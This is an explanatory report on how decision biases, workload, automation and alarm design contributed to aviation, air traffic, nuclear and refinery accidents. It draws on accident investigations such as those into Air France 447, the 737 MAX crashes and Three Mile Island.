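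One of the committee's warnings closely matches a point Bainbridge made in 1983. An autopilot can hold an aircraft steady while ice builds up or the fuel becomes unbalanced, hiding the problem from the pilot. This can make taking over dangerous even for a pilot whose skills are intact, because the aircraft may be much harder to control by the time the autopilot disconnects.

The accident figures Walsh reports don't show how many crashes involved lost skill. In a study of 41 of these accidents, 11 pilots flying by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. Their skills may have faded since they qualified, but they had also decided to keep going.

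## How do ordinary decision biases lead skilled people into danger?

Skilled people often get into danger by carrying on with a plan that made sense when they made it. Psychologists explain many of these cases by decision biases, which are tendencies to judge or choose in a particular direction for reasons that should not matter. Unlike automation bias, they need no machine. Four of them matter most here:

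- Plan continuation bias is keeping to the original plan although conditions now call for another.
- Framing effects occur when people choose differently because the same options look like losses instead of gains.
- Anchoring is letting an early figure pull later estimates towards it.
- Confirmation bias is favouring evidence that supports what one already believes.

Much of the research concerns private pilots flying by sight who continue into cloud or poor visibility. These flights caused 2.5 percent of US general aviation accidents between 1990 and 1997 but about 11 percent of the deaths, according to *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000).

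### Keeping to the plan

On 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas for Little Rock, Arkansas, more than two hours late. According to a NASA presentation (2009), the airline's dispatcher suggested hurrying the approach because of thunderstorms. The crew judged from their radar that the storms were about 15 miles from the airport and that they had time to land. They then received one report after another of shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility. They changed runways, tried a visual approach, switched to an instrument approach and landed in the storm. The aircraft left the runway at high speed, and 11 people died, including the captain.

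Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006), in *The Limits of Expertise*, reviewed this accident and 18 others that US investigators had attributed mainly to airline crews. For each accident, they asked why any crew with only the information that crew had might have made the same mistakes. Berman and Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19. In an earlier analysis of a set of airline accidents, *Risk Perception*, Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002) attribute about three-quarters of the tactical decision errors to crews continuing with a plan despite signs that conditions had changed.

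These counts depend on an analyst's judgment, after a crash, that the signs warranted a new plan. A fairer test would put two groups of pilots in the same position in the same weather, one after flying the approach and the other starting from that point. If both groups chose to land equally often, having a plan would have made no difference.

### Airliners in thunderstorms

Accident files also leave out the crews who continued and landed safely. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) used radar to track every aircraft arriving in the Dallas area during 63 hours of thunderstorms. The table shows how often aircraft that met heavy storms flew through them.

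| Aircraft that met heavy storms | Flew through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25 km from the airport | 157 of 611 | 26% |
| Within 25 km | 266 of 297 | 90% |
| Within 25 km, no aircraft on the same route in the past ten minutes | 22 of 51 | 43% |
| Within 25 km, following another aircraft | 211 of 220 | 96% |
| More than 25 km away, not running late | 31 of 175 | 18% |
| More than 25 km away, running late | 14 of 36 | 39% |

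This is consistent with pilots finding it harder to give up a plan as they get closer to completing it. But pilots have other reasons to fly through a storm near an airport. A pilot who turns away loses a place in the landing queue and may have to fly much farther. The aircraft's own radar also works less well near the ground. And a pilot whose predecessor has just landed safely has some evidence that the route is passable, although dangerous winds can develop in the few minutes between two aircraft. The large gap between leaders and followers suggests that this evidence strongly influenced pilots' decisions.

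Pilots also usually continue an approach when the aircraft itself is badly placed. Airlines limit speed, height and rate of descent for the last part of an approach, and pilots who exceed those limits should usually climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, report that pilots continue 97 percent of these unstable approaches. Berman and Dismukes argue that each time pilots break a rule and land safely, they learn to think the risk is small.

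### Effort already spent, or misjudged weather?

One explanation for pressing on is the sunk cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already invested time or money in it. Some accident data fit this. *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather* (Batt and O'Hare, 2005) examined 491 Australian reports. In 123 cases, a pilot flying by sight had entered cloud or poor visibility and the completed share of the route was known. About 28 percent of these cases happened in the last fifth of the route, compared with the 20 percent expected if they were evenly spread.

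That excess is modest, and sunk cost is only one possible reason for it. Pilots near their destination may also feel the pull of an almost finished task, which Cambridge University Press' *Why pilots sometimes persist when it's safer to stop* describes as a cause in its own right. Another possible reason is that weather forecasts become less reliable as a flight goes on.

Pilots may also continue because they don't realize how bad the weather is. Wiegmann and Goh had 32 pilots without instrument qualifications fly a simulated trip of about an hour. After 45 minutes, visibility fell from five miles to two, below the legal limit for flying by sight. Within the next five minutes, 10 pilots chose to divert and 22 kept going. On average, those who diverted judged the visibility correctly, while those who continued overestimated it by about 1.4 miles. The pilots who continued also rated their own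 skill more highly than those who diverted.

Wiegmann and Goh classified 87 percent of pilots correctly using their visibility estimates, self-rated skill and how often they said they took risks. Guessing that every pilot would continue would already have been right 69 percent of the time. The pilots estimated visibility after deciding whether to continue, so some may have adjusted their estimates to fit their decisions.

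In a later experiment, *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) tested the two explanations by varying when pilots met bad weather. Pilots who met it early in the flight flew on for longer before diverting than those who met it late, and were also more optimistic about the weather. If sunk cost were the main cause, the pilots who met it late should have flown on for longer.

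However, *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024) found that pilots who had already flown farther were more likely to continue under low cloud along a coast. The 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights and broke the visual flight rules in 42 percent of them. Sunk cost may therefore matter in some situations, but the evidence for misjudged weather is more consistent.

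### Losses and gains

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risks, a pilot's decision to turn back can depend on what the pilot compares the outcomes with. Suppose turning back will certainly cost $500 for a hotel and a hire car, while carrying on has an even chance of costing nothing or $1,000. Compared with arriving as planned, both options are losses, and people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. But if the pilot starts by assuming that the $1,000 is already gone, turning back saves $500 for certain, and carrying on has an even chance of saving $1,000 or nothing. The options haven't changed, but the theory predicts that more people will choose the certain saving.

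In 1995 O'Hare and Smitheram tested whether framing affects pilots' decisions to fly on into bad weather. According to Wiegmann and Goh, pilots were less likely to continue when the researchers encouraged them to think of continuing in terms of losses and diverting in terms of gains. The effect did not appear when pilots framed the choice in their own way. Wording from a dispatcher or passenger could therefore change a pilot's decision, but the experiment gives little reason to think that framing explains what pilots do when no one else frames the choice for them.

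A precautionary landing, in which a pilot lands in a field before the weather gets worse, shows how a fear of losses could still be dangerous. In Batt and O'Hare's data, 29 percent of these landings damaged the aircraft, compared with 17 percent of flights into cloud or poor visibility. But about 12 percent of the flights into cloud were fatal, while only one of the 60 precautionary landings caused even a serious injury. A pilot who concentrates on avoiding damage could therefore choose the option that is more likely to kill. (Uneventful landings in fields may go unreported, so the true rate of damage is probably lower.)

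Berman and Dismukes think pilots accept a very small risk of a crash to avoid the certain inconvenience of a go-around. People who buy insurance do the reverse and accept a small certain loss to avoid an unlikely large one, so the tendency isn't universal.

### Anchoring on a forecast

One morning in June 2015, the forecast for Hamilton Airport in New Zealand was for a few clouds at 3,000 feet, but about an hour later the cloud was at 200 feet. A pilot who had read the forecast before leaving might look at the sky and still judge the weather too favourably. New Zealand investigators suggested that something like this may have happened to a pilot who flew into cloud, became disoriented and crashed into the sea.

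Walmsley (2016), in *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, tested whether an earlier forecast affects how pilots judge the weather. The study showed 201 pilots five computer-generated views from a cockpit, all with a cloud base of 2,500 feet and visibility of 16 kilometres. With each view, the pilots read an earlier forecast that was either better or worse than these conditions. After a good forecast, they estimated the cloud base at 2,468 feet and visibility at 15.5 kilometres on average. After a poor one, their average estimates were 1,756 feet and 11.5 kilometres. The forecasts influenced judgements of cloud height just as much among pilots with more than 1,000 flight hours as among the rest.

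The forecasts clearly affected the estimates, but not in a way that would have put these pilots in danger, because the estimates were almost exactly right after a good forecast and too pessimistic after a poor one. Giving a forecast some weight is also sensible when the only other evidence is a still picture. A better test for bias would use a figure that pilots know to be useless, such as a forecast for another day. If the figure did not change their estimates, they would not be anchoring on it.

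### Looking for reassuring signs

When a pilot is deciding whether a route is safe, one good reason not to fly it should outweigh several encouraging signs. Walmsley asked 278 pilots to imagine, for example, that a passenger felt sick and wanted to land at an airfield behind a rain shower. They had to choose which of three statements was most useful for deciding whether they could safely continue. Two were reassuring: the pilot could see through the shower, and another aircraft had flown that way safely ten minutes earlier. The third was that the pilot would almost certainly end up in cloud.

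Over five such problems, pilots chose the warning an average of 1.78 times, compared with 1.67 expected by chance. In *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather-Related Decision Making*, Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey found no evidence that pilots favoured contrary evidence. That is worrying, but it doesn't show a preference for reassuring evidence, which would have put the average well below 1.67.

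Pilots also differed from one another in ways the average does not show. If everyone had chosen at random, about 37 would never have picked the warning and about one would have picked it every time, but the actual numbers were 69 and 14. So some pilots do seem to look for reassurance and others for signs of trouble. Experience did not help, since pilots with more than 1,000 hours chose the warning slightly less often than the rest.

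In *Biased decision making in realistic extra-procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, Andersen and colleagues (2018) found signs of confirmation bias in industry too, among nuclear operators working in a simulator. Some operators also made mistakes because they applied knowledge of their home plant to a simulated plant that differed from it. The written procedures made the problem worse, and Andersen and colleagues suggest designing them with these biases in mind.

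### How workload and time pressure contribute

Questioning a plan takes mental capacity, and an operator under pressure has little to spare. On 5 March 2000, air traffic control brought Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 in too high and too fast towards a short runway at Burbank, California. At 1,000 feet above the ground, the aircraft was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the proper rate. The captain was busy trying to slow it down, and said afterwards that he had no idea it was going so fast. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft landed at 182 knots and crashed through a fence at the end of the runway.

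Continuing a bad approach creates more work, which leaves less time to ask whether the approach will succeed. Berman and Dismukes call this snowballing workload. On Flight 1420, the overloaded crew, who had been awake for more than 16 hours, forgot to set the wing panels that help an aircraft brake.

Conditions that worsen slowly make it even harder to reconsider. If visibility falls from five miles to two over half an hour, it drops by only a tenth of a mile each minute. A pilot who compares the view with that of a minute ago will never see a change big enough to prompt a new decision. Deciding in advance to turn back at three miles gives the pilot a clear point at which to act, but the pilot still has to estimate the visibility correctly.

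This account is plausible, but it comes mostly from accidents in which workload, fatigue and bad weather occurred together. Rhoda and Pawlak tried to isolate the effect of workload by comparing aircraft that had to make several turns before landing with those that flew straight in. Within 25 kilometres of the airport, 85 percent of the turning aircraft and 88 percent of the others flew through heavy storms. But only 16 aircraft flew straight in, and almost all the aircraft in both groups continued, so the comparison could hardly have detected an effect.

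### Bias or expert judgement?

Researchers in naturalistic decision making, who study how experts decide in real work, are sceptical of explaining accidents by bias. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. They recognized a fire as a familiar type, thought of an action that suited it, imagined how it would go and went ahead if they saw no problem. This method is fast and usually works well. On this view, the crew of Flight 1420 did what airline crews commonly do around storms, and people may call such decisions biased only when the result is bad.

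People judge decisions by their results. Walmsley asked 300 pilots to assess other pilots' decisions to fly. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the research, the participants tended to judge a decision much more harshly when the flight ended in a crash, even though the information available beforehand was the same.

Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposite sides of this debate, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy when the work has regular patterns and people get good feedback. Pilots who press on into bad weather often lack that feedback, because a pilot who makes a poor decision and lands safely learns that it was a good one. The regular patterns can also fail, as they did for the nuclear operators, when a familiar pattern appears in an unfamiliar plant.

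An experiment could help distinguish the two accounts by showing half the pilots the exact visibility and the legal limit. If those pilots turned back while the others continued, the others had probably misread the situation, as Klein's approach would suggest. If the informed pilots also continued, and did so more often after a long flight or a change of wording, that would be evidence of bias.

Findings on experience are mixed. More experienced pilots turned back sooner in the 2002 simulator study, which suggests they recognized the danger better. But in the 2024 study, the pilots who continued tended to be more active and better qualified than those who did not. Walmsley's experienced pilots did no better than novices at judging cloud height or choosing warnings, although they were looking at a still picture on a screen and had little chance to use the changing cues that experts rely on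 in flight.

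## What role did workload and automation play in major air accidents?

High workload and misunderstood automation have contributed to several major air accidents, usually by preventing people from recovering from a problem that had another cause. Four of the six accidents described here began with ice, a faulty sensor or a badly placed helicopter route. The most recent, at LaGuardia Airport in 2026, is still under investigation.

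### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Early the next morning, it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots in the cockpit, as the captain had just gone to rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Everyone on board died less than four and a half minutes later.

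France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in a 2012 report.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display becomes correct again |
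| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

The aircraft needed only small corrections to stay level, but the pilot pulled up so hard that it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and quickly lost speed. The wings then stalled because they met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot mostly held it up.

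The BEA attributed the first pull partly to startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event that can briefly disrupt a person's movements and thinking. Lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude probably made it worse. The BEA found it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make earlier. The recordings don't show his reason because he never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

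The cockpit's warning screen listed the consequences of unreliable airspeed in quick succession, but no message identified it as the problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An alarm about the aircraft's altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The BEA could not rule out that the pilots never took in the stall warning, as happened with alarms in the simulator experiments on inattentional deafness.

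The pilot may also have heard the warning and disbelieved it. He reduced thrust and said he had the impression that they "have speed", which suggests that he feared flying too fast. An A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a mode without that protection. His colleague read this change aloud, but the pilot may not have understood what it meant, which would be a case of mode confusion.

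The automation also encouraged the wrong response. The flight director disappeared and reappeared without any action by the crew, and for a time it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. If he followed it despite the stall warning, he made a commission error, but the only evidence that he did is that his inputs roughly matched the display.

Later, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speeds fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. Lowering the nose made the data valid again and restarted the warning, while raising the nose stopped it. At least twice, the pilot seems to have pulled up in response when the warning returned.

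Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had behaved in some of the same ways as the crew of Flight 447. Almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. These aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so the airline, Airbus and the regulators continued to rely on the procedure. The two co-pilots on Flight 447 had practised for stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

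According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had recognized the probes' deficiencies and began modifying aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash. The European regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 with 307 people on board approached San Francisco in clear weather and hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot had unintentionally turned off automatic control of airspeed and that the crew had not monitored the speed well enough to notice.

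The radio signal that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge their descent mainly by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. They were too high, and the mode confusion began when the pilot tried to descend faster:

1. He selected a mode that takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. The setting was 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. They were already below that, so the aircraft began to climb.
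2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. This put the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, into a "hold" mode that leaves the levers where the pilot has put them.
4. He descended by hand, expecting the autothrottle to maintain the speed.

The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103. The cockpit displays showed the falling speed and the word "HOLD".

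The pilot told investigators he had believed the autothrottle would add power before the aircraft became too slow. On a 777 it does so in most modes, but not in hold mode, and a pilot could fly for years without encountering this exception. An American test pilot and European regulators had questioned the same exception while assessing the later Boeing 787.

Mode confusion explains why the engines stayed at idle, but the crew could still have saved the aircraft by watching the speed. The NTSB inferred from the circumstances that they monitored it poorly because of expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, since nobody recorded where the pilots were looking. At 500 feet they were descending too fast with the engines at idle and should have gone around, but like most crews on unstable approaches, they continued. At about 200 feet they noticed that they were low and slow, but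 they didn't start to go around until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

The NTSB also criticized Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for failing to explain the autothrottle adequately. Asiana's policy emphasized full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on normal flights. The captain, who had little recent practice at visual approaches, had to make one in an aircraft he barely knew.

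### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall.

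Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It tilted the horizontal tail for up to about ten seconds at a time. A pilot could stop it with a switch on the control column, but it could restart five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

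The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall that wasn't happening. Other alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. While the crew worked on these problems, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose shorter corrections were not enough to offset it.

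A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening, with an extra pilot in the cockpit. They used two cut-off switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Their written report mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked the most useful information.

#### The assumption about pilots' responses

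When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would notice the movement, correct it promptly and use the cut-off switches if it continued. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the false stall warning and disagreeing instruments that a failed sensor would also cause. The tests therefore measured how pilots would handle one clear problem, while the real crews had several at once. The NTSB pointed this out in 2019 and found that the pilots' responses on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight had not matched Boeing's assumption.

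In 2020 a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond in four seconds. MCAS could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot would have about 1.1 degrees to undo after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten.

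Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manuals. They noted that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines at the time, which suggests that the problem went beyond Boeing.

The Ethiopian pilots had more information, because after the first crash Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines to use the cut-off switches. The crew used them, but the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. Flight data suggest that the crew then reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

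Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 report. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that the investigators had not sufficiently examined how the crew managed the aircraft's speed and thrust. Both views can be right, because the crew may have failed to reduce thrust because they were overloaded while dealing with a false stall warning and a diving aircraft.

### The Washington midair collision

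On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) gave a US Senate committee the full analysis from the investigation.

The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River, under the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. Most aircraft arriving from the south land on runway 1, but about five minutes before the collision the controller asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33. This would leave more room between arrivals for other aircraft to take off.

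#### The controller

One controller was handling both airport traffic and helicopters, jobs that two people could have done separately. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling about ten aircraft. He thought about asking for the jobs to be split but did not, because a helicopter then left the area. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds.

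Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. Their instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The controller agreed and turned to other aircraft. He meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter too, but never did. The NTSB thought he expected the helicopter to stay clear because this arrangement had worked so often before. He was relying on the helicopter crew in much the same way that people come to rely on an automatic system.

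An automatic conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision. Within two seconds, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and then told them to pass behind it. He should have given both crews a safety alert that included the other aircraft's position and an instruction, such as to turn or climb. The NTSB suggested that asking the question took less mental effort than issuing a safety alert. This is consistent with how workload affects people, but the instructor's earlier assurance may also have made the danger seem less urgent.

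There were enough staff to split the two jobs. The supervisor told investigators there had been only one helicopter at a time in the hour before the accident, although five had been on frequency at once. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and the limits on controllers' time without a break did not apply to supervisors. The NTSB blamed his reduced alertness on the long time he had spent supervising and on "his complacency".

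The evidence that the supervisor missed the rise in traffic is good, but the evidence that complacency was the reason is weaker. The research the NTSB cited on long periods of monitoring offers another explanation. Splitting the jobs might not have been a simple improvement, since some controllers thought combining them reduced workload by removing the need to coordinate. The NTSB concluded only that the helicopter crew "might" have received a better and earlier warning if the jobs had been separate.

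#### The two crews

The helicopter crew were flying with night vision goggles, and at the first warning the jet was one of several points of light near the horizon. The instructor said almost at once that he could see it, but he had probably not identified the right light. Radio interference had also cut out the word "circling", which might have told him that the jet would cross in front of the helicopter to reach runway 33. Only 5 to 7 percent of arrivals from the south used that runway, so he had good reason to expect traffic for runway 1.

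When the controller later told the crew to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone switch, which blocked the key words. The instructor then told the other pilot to move left. That would have taken them away from traffic for runway 1, but the jet was approaching from the left.

The helicopter was also too high, probably without its crew knowing. The route had a ceiling of 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low because several errors, each within permitted limits, had added up, so the crew would have seen about 178 feet at the moment of collision.

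The jet's collision avoidance system warned its pilots of nearby traffic 19 seconds before impact, when they were busy lining up with the runway. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on this warning unless they saw the other aircraft. The system could also instruct pilots to climb or descend, but not at such a low altitude. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), newer equipment could have given the crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

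#### The route

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several probable causes. The first is the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The report then lists the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It lists the controllers' workload and loss of situation awareness as causes after these.

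Flight records support this order. Of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. With so many flying too high, safety depended on a pilot or controller noticing every conflict in time. A less busy controller might have prevented this collision, but a route that kept helicopters well away from landing aircraft would have protected them even when the controller was busy.

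### The LaGuardia runway collision

On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events but no probable cause.

Two controllers were working in the tower shortly before midnight. One normally directed aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways, but was busy with an emergency on another aircraft. The other, who was responsible for the runways, had taken over radio calls on both frequencies. Seven emergency vehicles were waiting to cross the runway.

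| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:35:07 pm | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 11:36:51 | Red lights come on where the vehicles' taxiway meets the runway |
| 11:37:04 | The controller clears the vehicles to cross, with the jet about 130 feet above the ground |
| 11:37:12 | The controller gives another aircraft an instruction, then tells the leading truck to stop |
| 11:37:20 | The controller tells the truck to stop again; it is travelling at about 29 mph |
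| 11:37:21 | The red lights go out |
| About 11:37:24 | The jet and the truck collide |

The controller had cleared the jet to land just under two minutes before giving the truck permission to cross. He may have forgotten the jet while handling two streams of calls, but the preliminary report does not establish what he was thinking. He tried to correct the mistake within about ten seconds. A firefighter in the truck remembered hearing "stop stop stop" but did not know who it was for until he heard the truck's name, and by then the truck had entered the runway.

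LaGuardia has a surface detection system that tracks aircraft and vehicles and can warn controllers of a collision, but it gave no warning. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, which identifies a vehicle to the system, so the system had to rely on radar reflections. Because the vehicles were close together, their reflections kept merging and separating, and the controllers' display showed only two targets. The system could not reliably track the truck, so it did not predict that the truck would collide with the jet.

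The red lights, which the same system controls, did work, because they depend only on the position of the approaching aircraft. They were on when the truck started moving and stayed on until it reached the edge of the runway. The system then turned them off, as it is designed to do two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing. It isn't yet clear why the crew drove past them. The crew may have given the controller's permission more weight than the lights, or may not have noticed them.

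Investigators have published no evidence that the controller was relying on the detection system to warn him, so calling his mistake an omission error would be premature. He might have made the same mistake in a tower without such a system.

Staffing has become a central issue. Two days after the crash, the NTSB had already raised concerns about staffing procedures, according to Michigan Public's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026). The preliminary report found that having two controllers on duty matched the schedule for that shift. But *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* (Funk, 2026) reported on 28 August that two others had left before their shifts ended. An unnamed government official said they could have provided crucial backup. Former officials and other experts told Funk that leaving early was common across the country. The investigation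 will probably continue into 2027.

### How the accidents compare

| Accident | Sources of workload | Wrong or missing belief | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Hand-flying at high altitude while diagnosing a fault | Possibly that the aircraft was too fast or could not stall | Many, but none identified the airspeed fault |
| Asiana 214 | A high, steep approach by eye | That the autothrottle would maintain speed | A low-speed alert that came very late |
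| 737 MAX | Several faults to handle while the nose kept dropping | On Lion Air, no knowledge of MCAS | Several at once, including a false stall warning |
| Washington | One controller with up to 12 aircraft | That the helicopter crew had identified the jet and were below 200 feet | A late conflict alert; no avoidance instruction for the jet |
| LaGuardia | One controller on two frequencies | Not yet known | No alert in the tower, though the red lights worked |

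On Air France 447 and the 737 MAX flights, one fault caused both the emergency and many of the alerts, so the pilots were busiest when they least understood what was happening. In the two control towers, the overload came from traffic and combined jobs. Someone else could have shared that work in Washington, and perhaps at LaGuardia.

Several of the mistaken beliefs in these accidents would have been correct in most situations. The 777's autothrottle normally keeps the aircraft from flying too slowly, the A330's computers normally prevent a stall, and most aircraft approaching Washington from the south land on runway 1. Designers and regulators made similar mistakes about how crews would respond. Boeing expected pilots to recognize an MCAS fault quickly, and the authorities expected crews without airspeed readings to follow a procedure that earlier crews in that situation had not used.

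More warnings would not have helped in every accident. An alert in the LaGuardia tower might have prevented the truck from getting permission to cross. The Air France pilots already had more sounds and messages than they could use, and needed a message that identified the fault. The controller in Washington responded quickly to the alert, but did not then tell either crew where to look or turn.

*ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision* (Wilder, 2026) quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying that major accidents rarely, if ever, come from one failure. Flights that ended safely support this. Other crews lost their airspeed readings and kept control, an earlier Lion Air crew landed with the same faulty sensor, and helicopters regularly flew too high near Washington without a collision. But the crews and conditions were never exactly the same as in the accidents. The earlier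 Lion Air crew, for example, had a third pilot in the cockpit to help work out what was wrong.

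## What role did alarms and automation play in accidents at plants, at sea and on the road?

Alarms played a different role in each of these four accidents. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Milford Haven refinery had far more alarms than they could use. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the alarm that officers relied on could not detect the fault that contributed to the accident. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car delayed its emergency response because its developers worried about false alarms.

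### Three Mile Island

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. It discharged water for more than two hours, according to *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023).

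The control room had an indicator light for this valve. According to the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. A working valve closes when it receives the signal, so nobody would have learned the difference from years of normal operation.

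The operators also missed that closed valves were blocking the water from the emergency pumps. Physics Today quotes the commission's finding that an operator saw the pumps running but not the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the operators opened the valves.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. Even on ordinary days, the operators could learn little from a lit alarm, because at least 52 were always lit, according to a shift supervisor's testimony to the Kemeny Commission.

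There were signs that the relief valve was open. The pipe leading from it was hot, for example, but a valve had been leaking for some time and the operators were used to high readings there. They concentrated instead on a gauge that suggested the cooling system was too full. Their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

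Other investigations called operator error the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as an explanation for why they turned it down. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 supports the commission's view. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and their reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power. Since two crews made the same mistake, their shared training and equipment are a more likely cause than carelessness.

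### The Milford Haven refinery

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people.

As at Three Mile Island, the control room at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery had misleading information about a valve. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that the valve was shut when the control system indicated it was open. Liquid kept entering a vessel but could not drain out. It eventually overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas, and one of these pipes broke.

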